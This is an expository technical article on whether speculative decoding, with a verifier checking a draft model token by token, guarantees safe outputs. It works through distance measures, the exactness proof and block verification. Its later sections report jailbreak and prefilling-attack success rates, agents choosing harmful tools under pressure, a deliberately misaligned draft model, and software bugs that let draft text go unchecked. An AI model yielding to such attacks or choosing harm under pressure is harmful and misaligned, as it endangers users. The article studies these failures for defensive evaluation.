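# What token-level verification guarantees about an aligned model's outputs

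## Probability distributions over text and ways to compare them

Token-level verification methods generate text using a draft model and a verifier. The draft model, usually a small language model that takes little compute to run, proposes the next stretch of a response. The verifier then accepts or rejects the proposal one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The verifier is usually a larger language model, but it can also be a classifier or a fixed rule.

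Speculative decoding began as a way to generate text faster. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) used a small model to draft text for T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that verified the drafts. This made generation two to three times faster without changing the distribution of the large model's outputs. The same arrangement might also help with AI safety if the verifier is better aligned than the drafter, meaning that it more reliably behaves as its developers intend and avoids harmful answers. Perhaps the less trustworthy small model could then do most of the writing while the finished text stays as safe as the verifier's own. Whether this works depends on the combined system's probability distribution over responses, which describes what it emits and how often.

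### From next tokens to whole responses

At each step a language model takes the prompt and the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, plus a special symbol that ends the response. A sampler draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the end symbol comes up. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities along the way. For a response of three tokens, leaving the prompt out of the notation:

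p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁x₂) · p(end | x₁x₂x₃)

The probability of a T-token response is the product of T + 1 next-token probabilities, one for each token and one for the end symbol. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh et al., 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings and treats next-token probabilities as one way to factor it. Without the end symbol's factor, the product is the probability that a response *begins* with those tokens, however it continues. A token-level verifier can use only these beginnings.

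The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A model that gave every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9 would produce that exact answer only about three times in 100,000. The probability of any one long text is therefore of little interest, and the useful quantities are the total probabilities of large sets of texts.

Sampling settings change the distribution too. Temperature flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, and truncation rules such as top-k discard all but the most likely tokens. Leviathan and colleagues point out that all of these are equivalent to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution; greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the extreme case where that token has probability 1. Here, q and p are the draft model's and verifier's distributions after such adjustments, so a proof about p at one temperature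 does not establish the same result for the same network at another temperature.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) explains how a model's next-token probabilities can sum to 1 at every step while the probabilities of all finite texts sum to less than 1. The remaining probability belongs to texts that never end. For example, if a model ends its text with probability 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the next, 1/16 at the one after, and so on, it has about a 58% chance of never stopping. A cap on length removes the problem, and most proofs about verification assume one.

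### Harm as a set of responses

Write s for the distribution of the responses that finally leave the whole system of draft, check and correction, the aligned decoder. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, set the problem up in this way. They treat any decoding procedure as a chain whose state is the text so far, fix the length by padding with end symbols, and compare the distribution of whole outputs with that of the large model. (Their letters run the other way, with p for the draft.)

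For a given prompt, a harmful event H is then the set of all complete responses that a competent judge would call harmful. Its probability under the verifier, p(H), is the sum of p(x) over the texts x in H. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, with a judge that returns yes or no on the whole response. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they generated one greedy answer per request, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may be the judge's mistakes, since even a rare misreading is likely to turn up in 10,000 answers. Still, for a typical safety-trained model p(H) is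 small but above zero on many prompts, so a guarantee has to be useful in that range.

Even a small probability of harm matters when a model answers many queries. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, a service that handles a million queries a day will produce one harmful response a day on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compute the chance of at least one failure as 1 minus the product of every query's chance of staying harmless. For this service, that chance is about 63% each day.

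### Three distances

One small example is enough to compute every measure. Let the whole response be a single token, A, B or C.

| Token | Draft q | Verifier p | Smaller of the two | q/p | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 4 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. There is no need to search through the events, because the distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences, and 1 minus the overlap, where the overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities. In the table the overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the distance is 0.3. The event {A} attains it, with 0.6 against 0.3. (The overlap has a practical meaning as well: Leviathan and colleagues show that their acceptance rule keeps a drafted token with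 exactly this probability, here 70%.)

If s lies within total variation distance δ of the verifier's distribution p, then s(H) ≤ p(H) + δ for every harmful event H. Because the error is additive, the bound is fine when p(H) is around 0.2 but nearly worthless when p(H) is one in a million. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) gives an example in which two models differ by 1% in total variation, and that entire 1% is copyrighted text that only one of them recites. The models are nearly the same by this measure, yet one of them infringes in one response out of a hundred.

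Max-divergence deals with this by using ratios. The max-divergence of s from p is the largest value of log(s(x)/p(x)) over all texts x that s can emit, and with base-2 logarithms its unit is the bit. If it equals k bits, then s(x) ≤ 2^k · p(x) for every text. Adding up over the texts in H gives

s(H) ≤ 2^k · p(H).

With a bound of one bit, a harm that occurs in one in a million of the verifier's responses can rise to at most two in a million. Vyas and colleagues prove the bound in this form. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, van Erven and Harremoës (2012) show that the largest probability ratio over events equals the largest ratio over single texts, so a bound that holds for every single text also holds for any set of texts.

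The largest ratio between two distributions depends on which one is the numerator. If the decoder sends out the unchecked draft, then s = q, and the largest q/p in the table is 2, for token A, which is one bit. The largest p/q is 4, for token C, which is two bits. For safety, the relevant ratio is s/p, the decoder's output over the trusted model. Bounding it limits only how much more likely s makes a text than p does, so s may still make any particular text much rarer. The largest s/p is infinite if s can produce even one text that p cannot.

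KL divergence is the average of the same log ratio, taken over the outputs of s. For the unchecked draft it is 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.1 · (−2) = 0.4 bits, and in the other direction it is 0.5 bits. Because it is an average, it can never exceed the maximum log ratio, and it is often much easier to measure or to train against. However, a small KL divergence only weakly limits how often rare outputs occur. Suppose p(H) is one in a million. A system can stay within one bit of KL divergence from p and still produce H in about 7% of its responses. The log ratio for H is then about 16 bits, but the average weights it by only 7%, and 7% of 16 is close to one.

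A KL bound therefore needs a further condition or inequality before it limits the probability of harm. Vyas and colleagues give one such condition. If the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average k, except with probability δ, then s(H) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · p(H) + δ, which is nearly the max-divergence bound with a small additive error. Without such a condition, one can bound the total variation distance instead. Pinsker's inequality, in bits, limits it to about √(0.35k). Above roughly 2.9 bits this bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − 2^(−k)), stays below 1 however large k is. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states both inequalities with natural logarithms. Van Erven and Harremoës also use natural logarithms, and their total variation is twice the one defined above.

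### Four kinds of guarantee

Proofs about verified decoding end in one of four kinds of statement, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

The strictest requirement is that the two distributions be equal, with s(x) = p(x) for every response x. Every event then has the same probability as under the verifier, including harms that nobody defined in advance. Yin and colleagues prove that standard speculative decoding meets this requirement over whole sequences with any draft model.

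The max-divergence bound limits a ratio of probabilities, s(H) ≤ 2^k · p(H). The limit on s(H) shrinks in proportion to p(H), so harmful outputs that are rare or impossible under the verifier remain so under s. The bound also limits total variation distance. If s(x) is never more than 2^k times p(x), the two distributions overlap by at least 2^(−k), so the distance between them is at most 1 − 2^(−k), which is one half when k = 1.

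The converse does not hold, because under a bounded difference, |s(H) − p(H)| ≤ δ, a text the verifier would never generate can still appear with probability up to δ. This difference is nonetheless the natural unit for schemes that trade some fidelity for speed, and Yin and colleagues use it to measure how much fidelity those schemes lose.

The last kind of guarantee restricts which texts can occur at all, so that s(x) = 0 for every text that fails some test. A filter that never errs gives such a guarantee without reference to p, but the guarantee does not fix the proportions among the permitted texts. If token A is banned in the example, one decoder might return B and C in the verifier's proportions, about 0.43 and 0.57, while another might keep the draft's proportions, 0.75 and 0.25. Both obey the ban, yet their probabilities for C differ by more than a factor of two. For the decoder that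 keeps the verifier's proportions, a result of van Erven and Harremoës shows that the divergence from p is minus the logarithm of the probability that p gave to the permitted set. Here that is 0.51 bits for both KL and max-divergence. The other decoder has a max-divergence of 1.32 bits from p, because it emits B two and a half times as often as p does.

### A stronger verifier and a better-aligned one

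Apart from outright restrictions, these guarantees compare the model with p, so they are only as good as p. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks for it back. Even the "safe" reference model will repeat the text, so a bound on the probability ratio to that model holds without preventing the copying. They regard this as acceptable for copyright, but it would be less acceptable for instructions on making a weapon.

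In speculative decoding the verifier is normally the bigger and more capable model, but nothing in the mathematics implies that it is safer, and the evidence on models is mixed. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a safe tool that kept failing and a harmful tool that would do the same job, then raised the pressure to finish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful tool in 79.0% of scenarios, while OpenAI's o3, a model of the same generation, was among the least inclined to. *PropensityBench* concludes that general capability and the propensity to choose harm are largely decoupled.

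Fine-tuning can make a model more misaligned without lowering its scores on capability tests. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on thirteen narrow datasets of the kind that induces wider misbehaviour. Averaged over the datasets, Qwen3-8B gained one percentage point on capability tests, while its rates of misaligned behaviour moved 24% of the way from their starting values to the worst possible. Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3 points and moved 22% of the way. Both models also gave more incoherent answers after training, which the misalignment scores exclude, so the results do not completely separate capability from misalignment.

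*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. A more capable verifier will therefore often score better on safety benchmarks. A developer choosing a verifier would want to know whether the better score reflects greater safety or only greater capability.

Suppose C is the harmful response in the three-token example. The draft model emits C 10% of the time and the verifier emits it 40% of the time, so a decoder that exactly reproduces the verifier's distribution p makes C four times as likely as it would be under the draft model alone.

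## Speculative sampling and why its output matches the verifier exactly

Speculative sampling is the standard way for a decoder to reproduce the verifier's distribution even when the draft model writes most of the tokens. Two groups devised it independently. Leviathan and colleagues at Google Research released their version in November 2022, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind released theirs in February 2023, in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. The DeepMind group used a 4-billion-parameter draft model to make Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, run 2 to 2.5 times faster.

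Both groups exploited the fact that a large model spends most of its running time moving its weights through memory, and it has to move them whether it processes one token or several. Scoring a handful of proposed tokens therefore takes about as long as generating one.

### The algorithm

A round starts from the prompt and the text emitted so far.

1. The draft model writes K tokens in the ordinary way, one after another. The system stores the distribution q from which it drew each of them.
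2. The verifier reads the text with all K proposals attached. In one pass it computes its own distribution p at each of the K positions, and at the position after the last.
3. The system goes through the proposals from left to right. It accepts a token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so a token that the verifier finds at least as likely as the draft model did always passes.
4. At the first rejection, the system throws away that token and every proposal after it. It fills the gap with a draw from the residual distribution, which is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and the round ends.
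5. If all K proposals pass, the system draws one more token from p at the next position, which the verifier has already computed in step 2.

Each verifier pass adds between 1 and K + 1 tokens, so a bad draft model wastes computation but never requires more verifier passes than ordinary sampling. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 97-million-parameter model generated a 38-token sentence in 9 passes, with a 6-million-parameter model as its drafter.

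### Exactness for one token

Given the text so far, the next token can be x either because the draft model proposes x and x is accepted, or because the draft model's proposal is rejected and x is then drawn from the residual distribution.

The probability that the draft model proposes x and x passes is

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

For the other route we need the overall chance of a rejection, which is whatever the acceptances leave over:

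1 − Σ min(p, q) = Σ (p − min(p, q)) = Σ max(0, p − q).

This sum is also the constant that turns max(0, p − q) into a proper probability distribution. Multiplying the chance of a rejection by the residual probability of x therefore cancels the constant, and leaves max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two routes gives

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

If the draft model gives a token more probability than the verifier does, the first term is p(x) and the second is zero. Otherwise, the first term is q(x) and the second is p(x) − q(x). The sum is p(x) in both cases. Both papers that introduced the method give this proof.

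Here is the calculation for the three-token example, in which q was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and p was 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Token | Draft model proposes | Passes the check | Residual draw adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The draft model proposes A twice as often as the verifier would, so the check rejects half of those proposals. It always accepts B and C. C is the only token the draft model proposes less often than the verifier would, so the residual distribution puts all its mass on C, and C replaces every rejected A.

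If a designer omits the residual draw and instead resamples from the draft model after each rejection until a token is accepted, the accepted tokens still come out in proportion to min(p, q). But nothing supplies the missing max(0, p − q), so the proof no longer holds. Rescaled to sum to 1, the output probabilities are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, with C falling from 40% to 14%.

Drawing the replacement from p itself may look safer, since p is the trusted distribution, but it fails too. The accepted tokens already contain the full share of A and of B, so a draw from p adds a surplus of both, and the output becomes 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. (Classical rejection sampling needs no residual, because it lowers the acceptance rates until the accepted tokens are already in p's proportions. In this example it would keep only 25% of the proposals.)

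### From one token to a whole response

Chen and colleagues prove the result for one token and apply it position by position. Yin and colleagues write out the induction for whole texts. Suppose that for every text of t tokens, the probability s that the output begins with that text equals the verifier's probability p. By the one-token result, the next token then follows p given that beginning. Multiplying,

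s(x₁…xₜ₊₁) = s(x₁…xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) = p(x₁…xₜ₊₁).

The induction starts from the prompt, where the claim holds trivially because no tokens have been sampled yet. The end symbol counts as a token, so the argument also applies to complete responses.

This depends on the next token following p regardless of how the system arrived at the current text. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) explains that the next token follows p given the text before it, whether it is an accepted proposal, a residual draw or the extra token after a fully accepted draft. Step 4 discards the rest of the draft after a rejection because those proposals were based on the rejected token. If the residual draw replaces "Lyon" with "Paris", the leftover proposals are a continuation of "Lyon", and the verifier's stored probabilities for them also assume "Lyon".

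The proof by Yin and colleagues assumes that the draft model writes to the end of the text in every round, whereas real systems draft short blocks. Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues (2024), in *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding*, cover blocks of any fixed length K. They take the tokens that one round emits and have the verifier extend them to K + 1 by ordinary sampling. The complete responses have the verifier's distribution if and only if those K + 1 tokens always have the verifier's joint distribution. A single round is therefore enough to judge a new acceptance rule, as long as the check covers the whole block and not only its first token.

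The output matches the verifier's distribution even if the draft model is poor. Leviathan and colleagues drafted with a bigram model, a table of which token tends to follow which, and they point out that even random tokens would work. But the q in the acceptance rule must be the distribution the token was actually sampled from. Suppose the system has stored probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, while the draft model samples them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The system then accepts every proposed C and replaces half of the proposed A's with C, so it emits C 70% of the time instead of 40%. Using different temperatures for sampling and for the stored probabilities would be enough to cause this kind of error.

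Rounding also matters a little, so Chen and colleagues claim exactness only "within hardware numerics". A computer that scores five tokens together may round differently from one that scores them one at a time. In their tests, Chinchilla scored 0.112 without speculative sampling and 0.114 with it on a measure of summary quality, and 45.1% and 47.0% on programming problems. The theorem predicts similar scores like these, but averages would not reveal a change in something that happens once in a million responses.

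### Rejections measure the distance between the models

The chance of a rejection, Σ max(0, p − q), is the total variation distance between the draft model and the verifier at that position (0.3 in the example). A running count of rejections therefore measures how far apart the two models are, averaged over the texts they have generated.

Leviathan and colleagues report such measurements for T5-XXL translating from English to German at temperature 1. A 77-million-parameter draft model had 62% of its tokens accepted, which means an average distance of 0.38, and made generation 2.6 times faster. An 800-million-parameter model had 71% accepted, but the speed-up was only 1.4 times because it took longer to write its drafts. The bigram table had 19% accepted. All three systems have the same output distribution, so a high rejection rate tends to slow generation without making the text worse.

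If every proposal passed independently with the same probability α, a round with K proposals would yield on average

(1 − α^(K+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.7 and K = 3 this is about 2.5. Real acceptance rates vary with the text, and *Lossless but Not Free* found that they fall further into the draft, which is one reason why long drafts underperform.

Yin and colleagues do without the independence assumption. They prove that the expected number of rejections in a response of T tokens is the sum of the expected distances:

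E[rejections] = Σₜ E[ TV( q(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁), p(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ) ], for t from 1 to T.

The expectation is taken over beginnings sampled from the verifier's distribution. The proof relies on exactness here, because the draft model proposed most of those beginnings and the check is what gives them that distribution. In a simulation with 50-token texts, the formula gave 16.41 rejections, and the simulated average converged to that figure after about 5,000 runs. If we ignore the compute used for drafting and count one verifier pass per rejection, this is about a third of the 50 passes that ordinary sampling needs.

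Yin and colleagues prove that no exact rule can reject less often than speculative sampling does, among rules that judge each proposed token by that token and the text before it and draw replacements from any distribution. In the example, a rule that accepted A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 would emit A at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. This is already more than the verifier's 30%, and replacement draws can only add to it. An exact rule can therefore accept a token with probability at most min(1, p/q), so its rejection rate is at least the total variation distance. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives this limit as the motive for relaxed rules, which are faster but introduce some bias.

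### Judging a block together

The optimality result does not cover rules that look at the tokens after a proposal before deciding whether to keep it. Sun and colleagues use such a rule, which they call block verification, to keep more of each draft while remaining exact.

Their example is a language with two tokens, here D and E, whose probabilities never depend on the preceding text. The verifier gives D probability 1/3 and E probability 2/3, and the draft model swaps these probabilities. When tokens are checked one at a time, a drafted D passes half the time and a drafted E always passes, so each token checked has a 2/3 chance of passing. With two drafted tokens, the expected number accepted is 2/3 + 4/9 = 10/9.

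The table gives the average number of accepted tokens for every pair that the draft model might write.

| Drafted pair | Draft q | Verifier p | Token by token | Block verification | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DE | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ED | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| EE | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 10/9 | 11/9 | 12/9 |

The unnecessary rejections are in the DE row. Both models write DE with probability 2/9, so no correction is needed. The token-by-token check still rejects the D half the time, because it tests the D without using the E that follows.

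Block verification keeps a running weight in place of separate ratios. It starts at w₀ = 1, and each drafted token updates it:

wᵢ = min(1, wᵢ₋₁ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)),

where p and q are conditional on the tokens before xᵢ. For DE the weight falls to 1/2 and then recovers to 1, so the rule keeps both tokens. For DD it falls to 1/2 and then to 1/4. The rule keeps that pair a quarter of the time, and otherwise drops both tokens and emits an E. In general it examines the whole block and keeps the longest stretch that passes. If it keeps i tokens and drops the rest, it draws the next one in proportion to max(0, wᵢ · p(x) − q(x)), which is the ordinary residual with the verifier's side scaled down by the weight.

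A drafted D in first position survives half the time under both methods. Exactness requires that rate, and Sun and colleagues prove more generally that the first i drafted tokens all survive with probability wᵢ. Block verification changes *when* the D survives. It always survives if an E follows it, but only a quarter of the time if another D does. Survivals are concentrated in the same blocks, which raises the average number of accepted tokens.

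Exactness can be checked by hand here. The output begins with DD in 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9 of cases and with DE in 2/9, both of which match the verifier's probabilities. It begins with ED either when the draft model writes ED and the rule keeps both tokens (1/9), or when the rule drops a DD, emits E, and the next round begins with D (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9). These add up to 2/9, which also matches the verifier, and EE takes the remaining 4/9.

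Reaching the ideal of 12/9 requires information that a real system lacks. An ideal rule would always accept ED and replace each rejected DD with EE. Choosing the second E requires the verifier's probabilities for pairs beginning with E, but the verifier has only scored continuations of the drafted D. In the toy language those probabilities are available anyway because they are the same after every token, which is not true of a real model.

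Sun and colleagues also describe a greedy variant that removes the cap of 1 from the weight. In a single round it does reach 12/9. It always accepts DE, ED and EE, accepts DD a quarter of the time, and replaces a rejected DD with a single E. If the system then continues as usual, the output begins with ED in 2/9 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3 of cases, whereas the verifier would write ED in only 2/9. The first token alone still has the right distribution, so a test of only first tokens would miss the error. Altering the target distribution for the next position (here, to force a second E) makes the greedy variant exact again, though ordinary block verification consistently did better in the experiments.

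Among all exact rules that fit the standard loop without such repairs, block verification yields the most tokens on average after any number of rounds. The practical gain is modest. In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models on eight datasets, with eight tokens drafted at a time, it raised the average output per verifier pass from 3.41 to 3.70 tokens and the speed-up over ordinary sampling from 2.30 to 2.45 times.

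### Several drafts and other extensions

A system can also draft several candidates for the same position. If the first candidate fails, the system checks the second against the residual distribution. It updates the residual after each further failure and draws from the last one if every candidate fails. In the A, B, C example, the residual after the first failure is entirely C. The second candidate is C 10% of the time, and C always passes, so the chance of rejection falls from 0.3 with one candidate to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 with two. Yin and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind, with whole draft sequences as the candidates, is exact over complete responses. They also find that extra drafts help most when the two models differ greatly.

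These parallel sequences simplify an earlier design, the draft tree, in which drafts share a beginning and then branch. Yin and colleagues credit Miao and colleagues with a 2023 proof that one tree-based system, SpecInfer, reproduces the large model's distribution. *UniVer* (2026) proves exactness for such trees by induction on the number of branching points, starting from a condition that each branching point must meet separately.

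*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) removes the wait between rounds. While the verifier checks one draft, a draft model on separate hardware predicts how many tokens will pass and which token will come next, and it prepares a new draft for each likely outcome. If one of the predictions is right, the next draft is ready at once; otherwise, the system drafts as usual. The check stays the same, so the exactness proof still applies. The system ran on average 30% faster than the strongest speculative decoders it was compared with.

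The theorem also applies beyond text. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, each of which draws a new state from a continuous bell-shaped distribution instead of a list of tokens. *Accelerating Diffusion Sampling via Speculative Draft Trees* (Bullo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that drafts trees of these steps, checks them in parallel, and draws from a residual distribution when no candidate passes. The images have exactly the target model's distribution, and generation was up to 8.3% faster than with an earlier exact method that drafts a single chain.

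Perhaps the most useful extension for an untrusted draft model is one that does not use the draft probabilities q. In *ReAnchor* (2026), the verifier draws its own token at every position, and the system keeps the draft tokens until the first disagreement, where it emits the verifier's token instead. Every emitted token is therefore a sample from p, and wrong draft probabilities cannot distort the output because the rule does not use them.

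*JetSpec++* (2026) gets the same distribution by treating each drafted token as if the draft model had given it probability 1. The system accepts the token with the verifier's probability for it, and otherwise draws from the verifier's distribution with that token removed. If the verifier gives the first drafted token probability 0.8, the second 0.5, and an alternative b to the second 0.3, the chance of emitting the first token and then b is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) × (0.3/0.5) = 0.24. This equals the verifier's own probability for that sequence, 0.8 × 0.3. The proof covers any draft whose tokens are fixed before verification begins, including one that another procedure has rewritten.

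Matching has a lower acceptance rate than the ratio rule. In the A, B, C example, the draft and the verifier's own sample agree with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.31, compared with 0.70 under the ratio rule. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) notes that matching can reject proposals even when the same model drafts and verifies. If the draft model here were identical to the verifier, the two samples would still agree only 34% of the time. Under greedy decoding, where each model always picks its most likely token, matching is optimal.

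## What an exact match says about harmful outputs

An exact decoder produces every harmful event H with the same probability as the verifier, so s(H) = p(H). H could be the set of responses that contain a particular slur, or the set whose innocent-looking steps together form a recipe for a poison. The equality therefore covers sequence-level harms, even though the check works one token at a time.

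To conclude that a deployed system is safe, one needs four premises:

1. The verifier rarely produces harm on the prompt in question, so p(H) is small.
2. The acceptance rule uses the verifier's full next-token probabilities.
3. Those probabilities include the temperature and truncation settings under which somebody tested the verifier.
4. The software and its arithmetic carry out the rule correctly.

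The exactness proof relies on premises 2 to 4, but nothing in it makes p(H) small.

### The verifier's own rate of harm

The probability of harm depends heavily on the prompt. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, gave Llama2-7b 330 harmful instructions, and it produced no harmful answers. They then tried a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. With 20 tokens prefilled, 34% of the attacks succeeded. For Vicuna-7b, a less carefully aligned model, the same attack raised the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 69%.

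An exact decoder has the same vulnerability to jailbreaks as the model it decodes. In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven kinds of jailbreak against Qwen3-32B, both alone and under ordinary speculative decoding with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time in both cases. For a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rates were 51% alone and 50% with speculative decoding. No single attack's success rate changed by more than three percentage points, though each attack's rate came from only 50 or 100 prompts.

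Exactness also removes any protection a safer draft model might offer. Suppose an attack leaves the verifier with a 35% chance of opening with "Sorry" and a 65% chance of opening with "Sure", while a safety-trained draft model would open with "Sorry" 95% of the time. Speculative sampling keeps 35 out of every 95 drafted "Sorry"s and replaces the rest with "Sure". The decoder then refuses 35% of the time, the same rate as the verifier alone.

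### Full probabilities and matching settings

Xu and colleagues also test SpecReason, an earlier method that doesn't use the verifier's probabilities. Instead, the verifier grades each drafted reasoning step from 0 to 9, and SpecReason keeps the steps with high grades. On the DeepSeek model, this raised the average attack success rate from 51% to 57%. The success rate of one attack, which hijacks the model's reasoning, rose from 46% to 74%. On Qwen3-32B with a 4-billion-parameter draft model, the average fell from 65% to 59%. Without the ratio rule, then, the rate of harm can rise or fall. Relaxed versions of the rule carry a similar risk, since *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an early deviation can turn a refusal into compliance.

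Premise 3 can fail because software does not always apply the sampling settings to p and q. According to the documentation for the rejection sampler in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, truncation is allowed for the extra token after a fully accepted draft, but speculative decoding does not support it. Developers debated this when LiuXiaoxuanPKU proposed a code change. One commenter asked for a proof of equivalence, and a reviewer suggested using the adjusted distributions of Leviathan and colleagues.

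Suppose a developer tested the verifier with a truncation rule that removes the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold 2% of the probability. A decoder that skips the truncation will emit at least one of the removed tokens in 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, of 100-token responses. Most of those tokens will be harmless, but the decoder exactly matches a distribution that nobody tested.

### Software that breaks the match

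Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, found published code that did not reproduce the verifier's output at all. The problem comes from batching, where a server processes several requests together to save time. After each round, one request may have accepted five drafted tokens and another only one, so the texts no longer line up in memory. The software then has to realign the stored positions and cached computations, or the model will continue from a scrambled context.

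Two research implementations, BSP and DSD, failed to reproduce the large model's outputs. Given the prompt "The weather today is", BSP repeated the word "not", and DSD produced placeholders for unknown words. Zhang and colleagues compared the greedy outputs of both implementations with those of the large model running alone, using three pairs of models. BSP matched on at most 3.5% of prompts and DSD on at most 0.2%. The reported speeds of both were competitive. ROUGE, a common quality score based on word overlap, can miss this kind of corruption.

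DSD had another bug that matters more for safety. It took the last token of each round from the draft model instead of the verifier. A harmful draft model would therefore write some of the text unchecked, and the verifier would continue from that text. DSD's faults were easy to notice because the output was garbled, but with a fluent draft model, this bug alone might produce readable text.

Zhang and colleagues' own corrected versions matched the large model on 90.8% to 97.3% of prompts. They attribute the remaining mismatches to rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen and therefore the text that follows. A separate test with vLLM supports this. On one type of graphics chip, with arithmetic routines that give the same result for any batch size, all 80 outputs matched. Without those routines, 62 of 80 matched under batched speculative decoding and 66 of 80 under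 ordinary batched decoding. Most of the discrepancy therefore came from batching and would have occurred without a draft model.

Even a high match rate on ordinary prompts puts no useful limit on how often rare harmful outputs occur. The match rate measures how often the text changes, and most wording changes have nothing to do with safety.

### A harmful draft model at temperature zero

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether a draft model's alignment can affect verified outputs. The main experiment used three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models and 953 prompts covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. Each verifier answered alone and then with a draft model, always choosing its most likely token. This produced 16,783 samples, and further experiments added 48,072.

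In the strict comparison, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.7%) were byte-for-byte identical to the verifier's own. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding. Only 10 of those 267 changed the automatic safety classifier's verdict. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the three verifiers refused 79%, 97% and 98% of the time, with or without a draft model.

In the harshest test, Kadadekar trained a 1-billion-parameter draft model on human preference data with the labels reversed, so it learned to prefer the worse answer. It refused 2% of harmful requests on its own, compared with 93% for the normal draft model. When paired with an unmodified 3-billion-parameter verifier, it gave exactly the same outputs as the normal draft model on all 4,006 samples.

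The theorem predicts this exact match. At temperature zero, p gives probability 1 to the verifier's most probable token, so a drafted token passes only if it is that token. Kadadekar therefore presents the result as a check that the software works, not as a discovery. The paper gives no acceptance rates for the harmful draft model. A sharp drop in those rates on harmful prompts would have been good confirmation that the two models were choosing different tokens and that the verifier was rejecting the draft model's choices.

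The total of 48,072 samples makes the evidence look broader than it is. Half of them, 24,036, repeat the main experiment with two random seeds, which should have no effect at temperature zero and had none. Another 4,006 come from a 70-billion-parameter verifier that refused 83.9% of 700 AdvBench requests when paired with its draft model, but Kadadekar never ran it alone, so there is no baseline. A further 12,018 test a different number format, under which only 36% to 53% of outputs stayed identical, although no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points. The abstract gives that same range as the share of outputs that changed. The remaining samples are the 4,006 with the harmful draft model and 4,006 with a compressed one, which also left every output unchanged.

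Kadadekar limits the conclusion to two model families, run on vLLM 0.19 at temperature zero with single-turn prompts and no draft trees. For each pair of models, the design could reliably detect only differences in safety rates of at least about 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points, so the identical outputs are stronger evidence than the similar rates.

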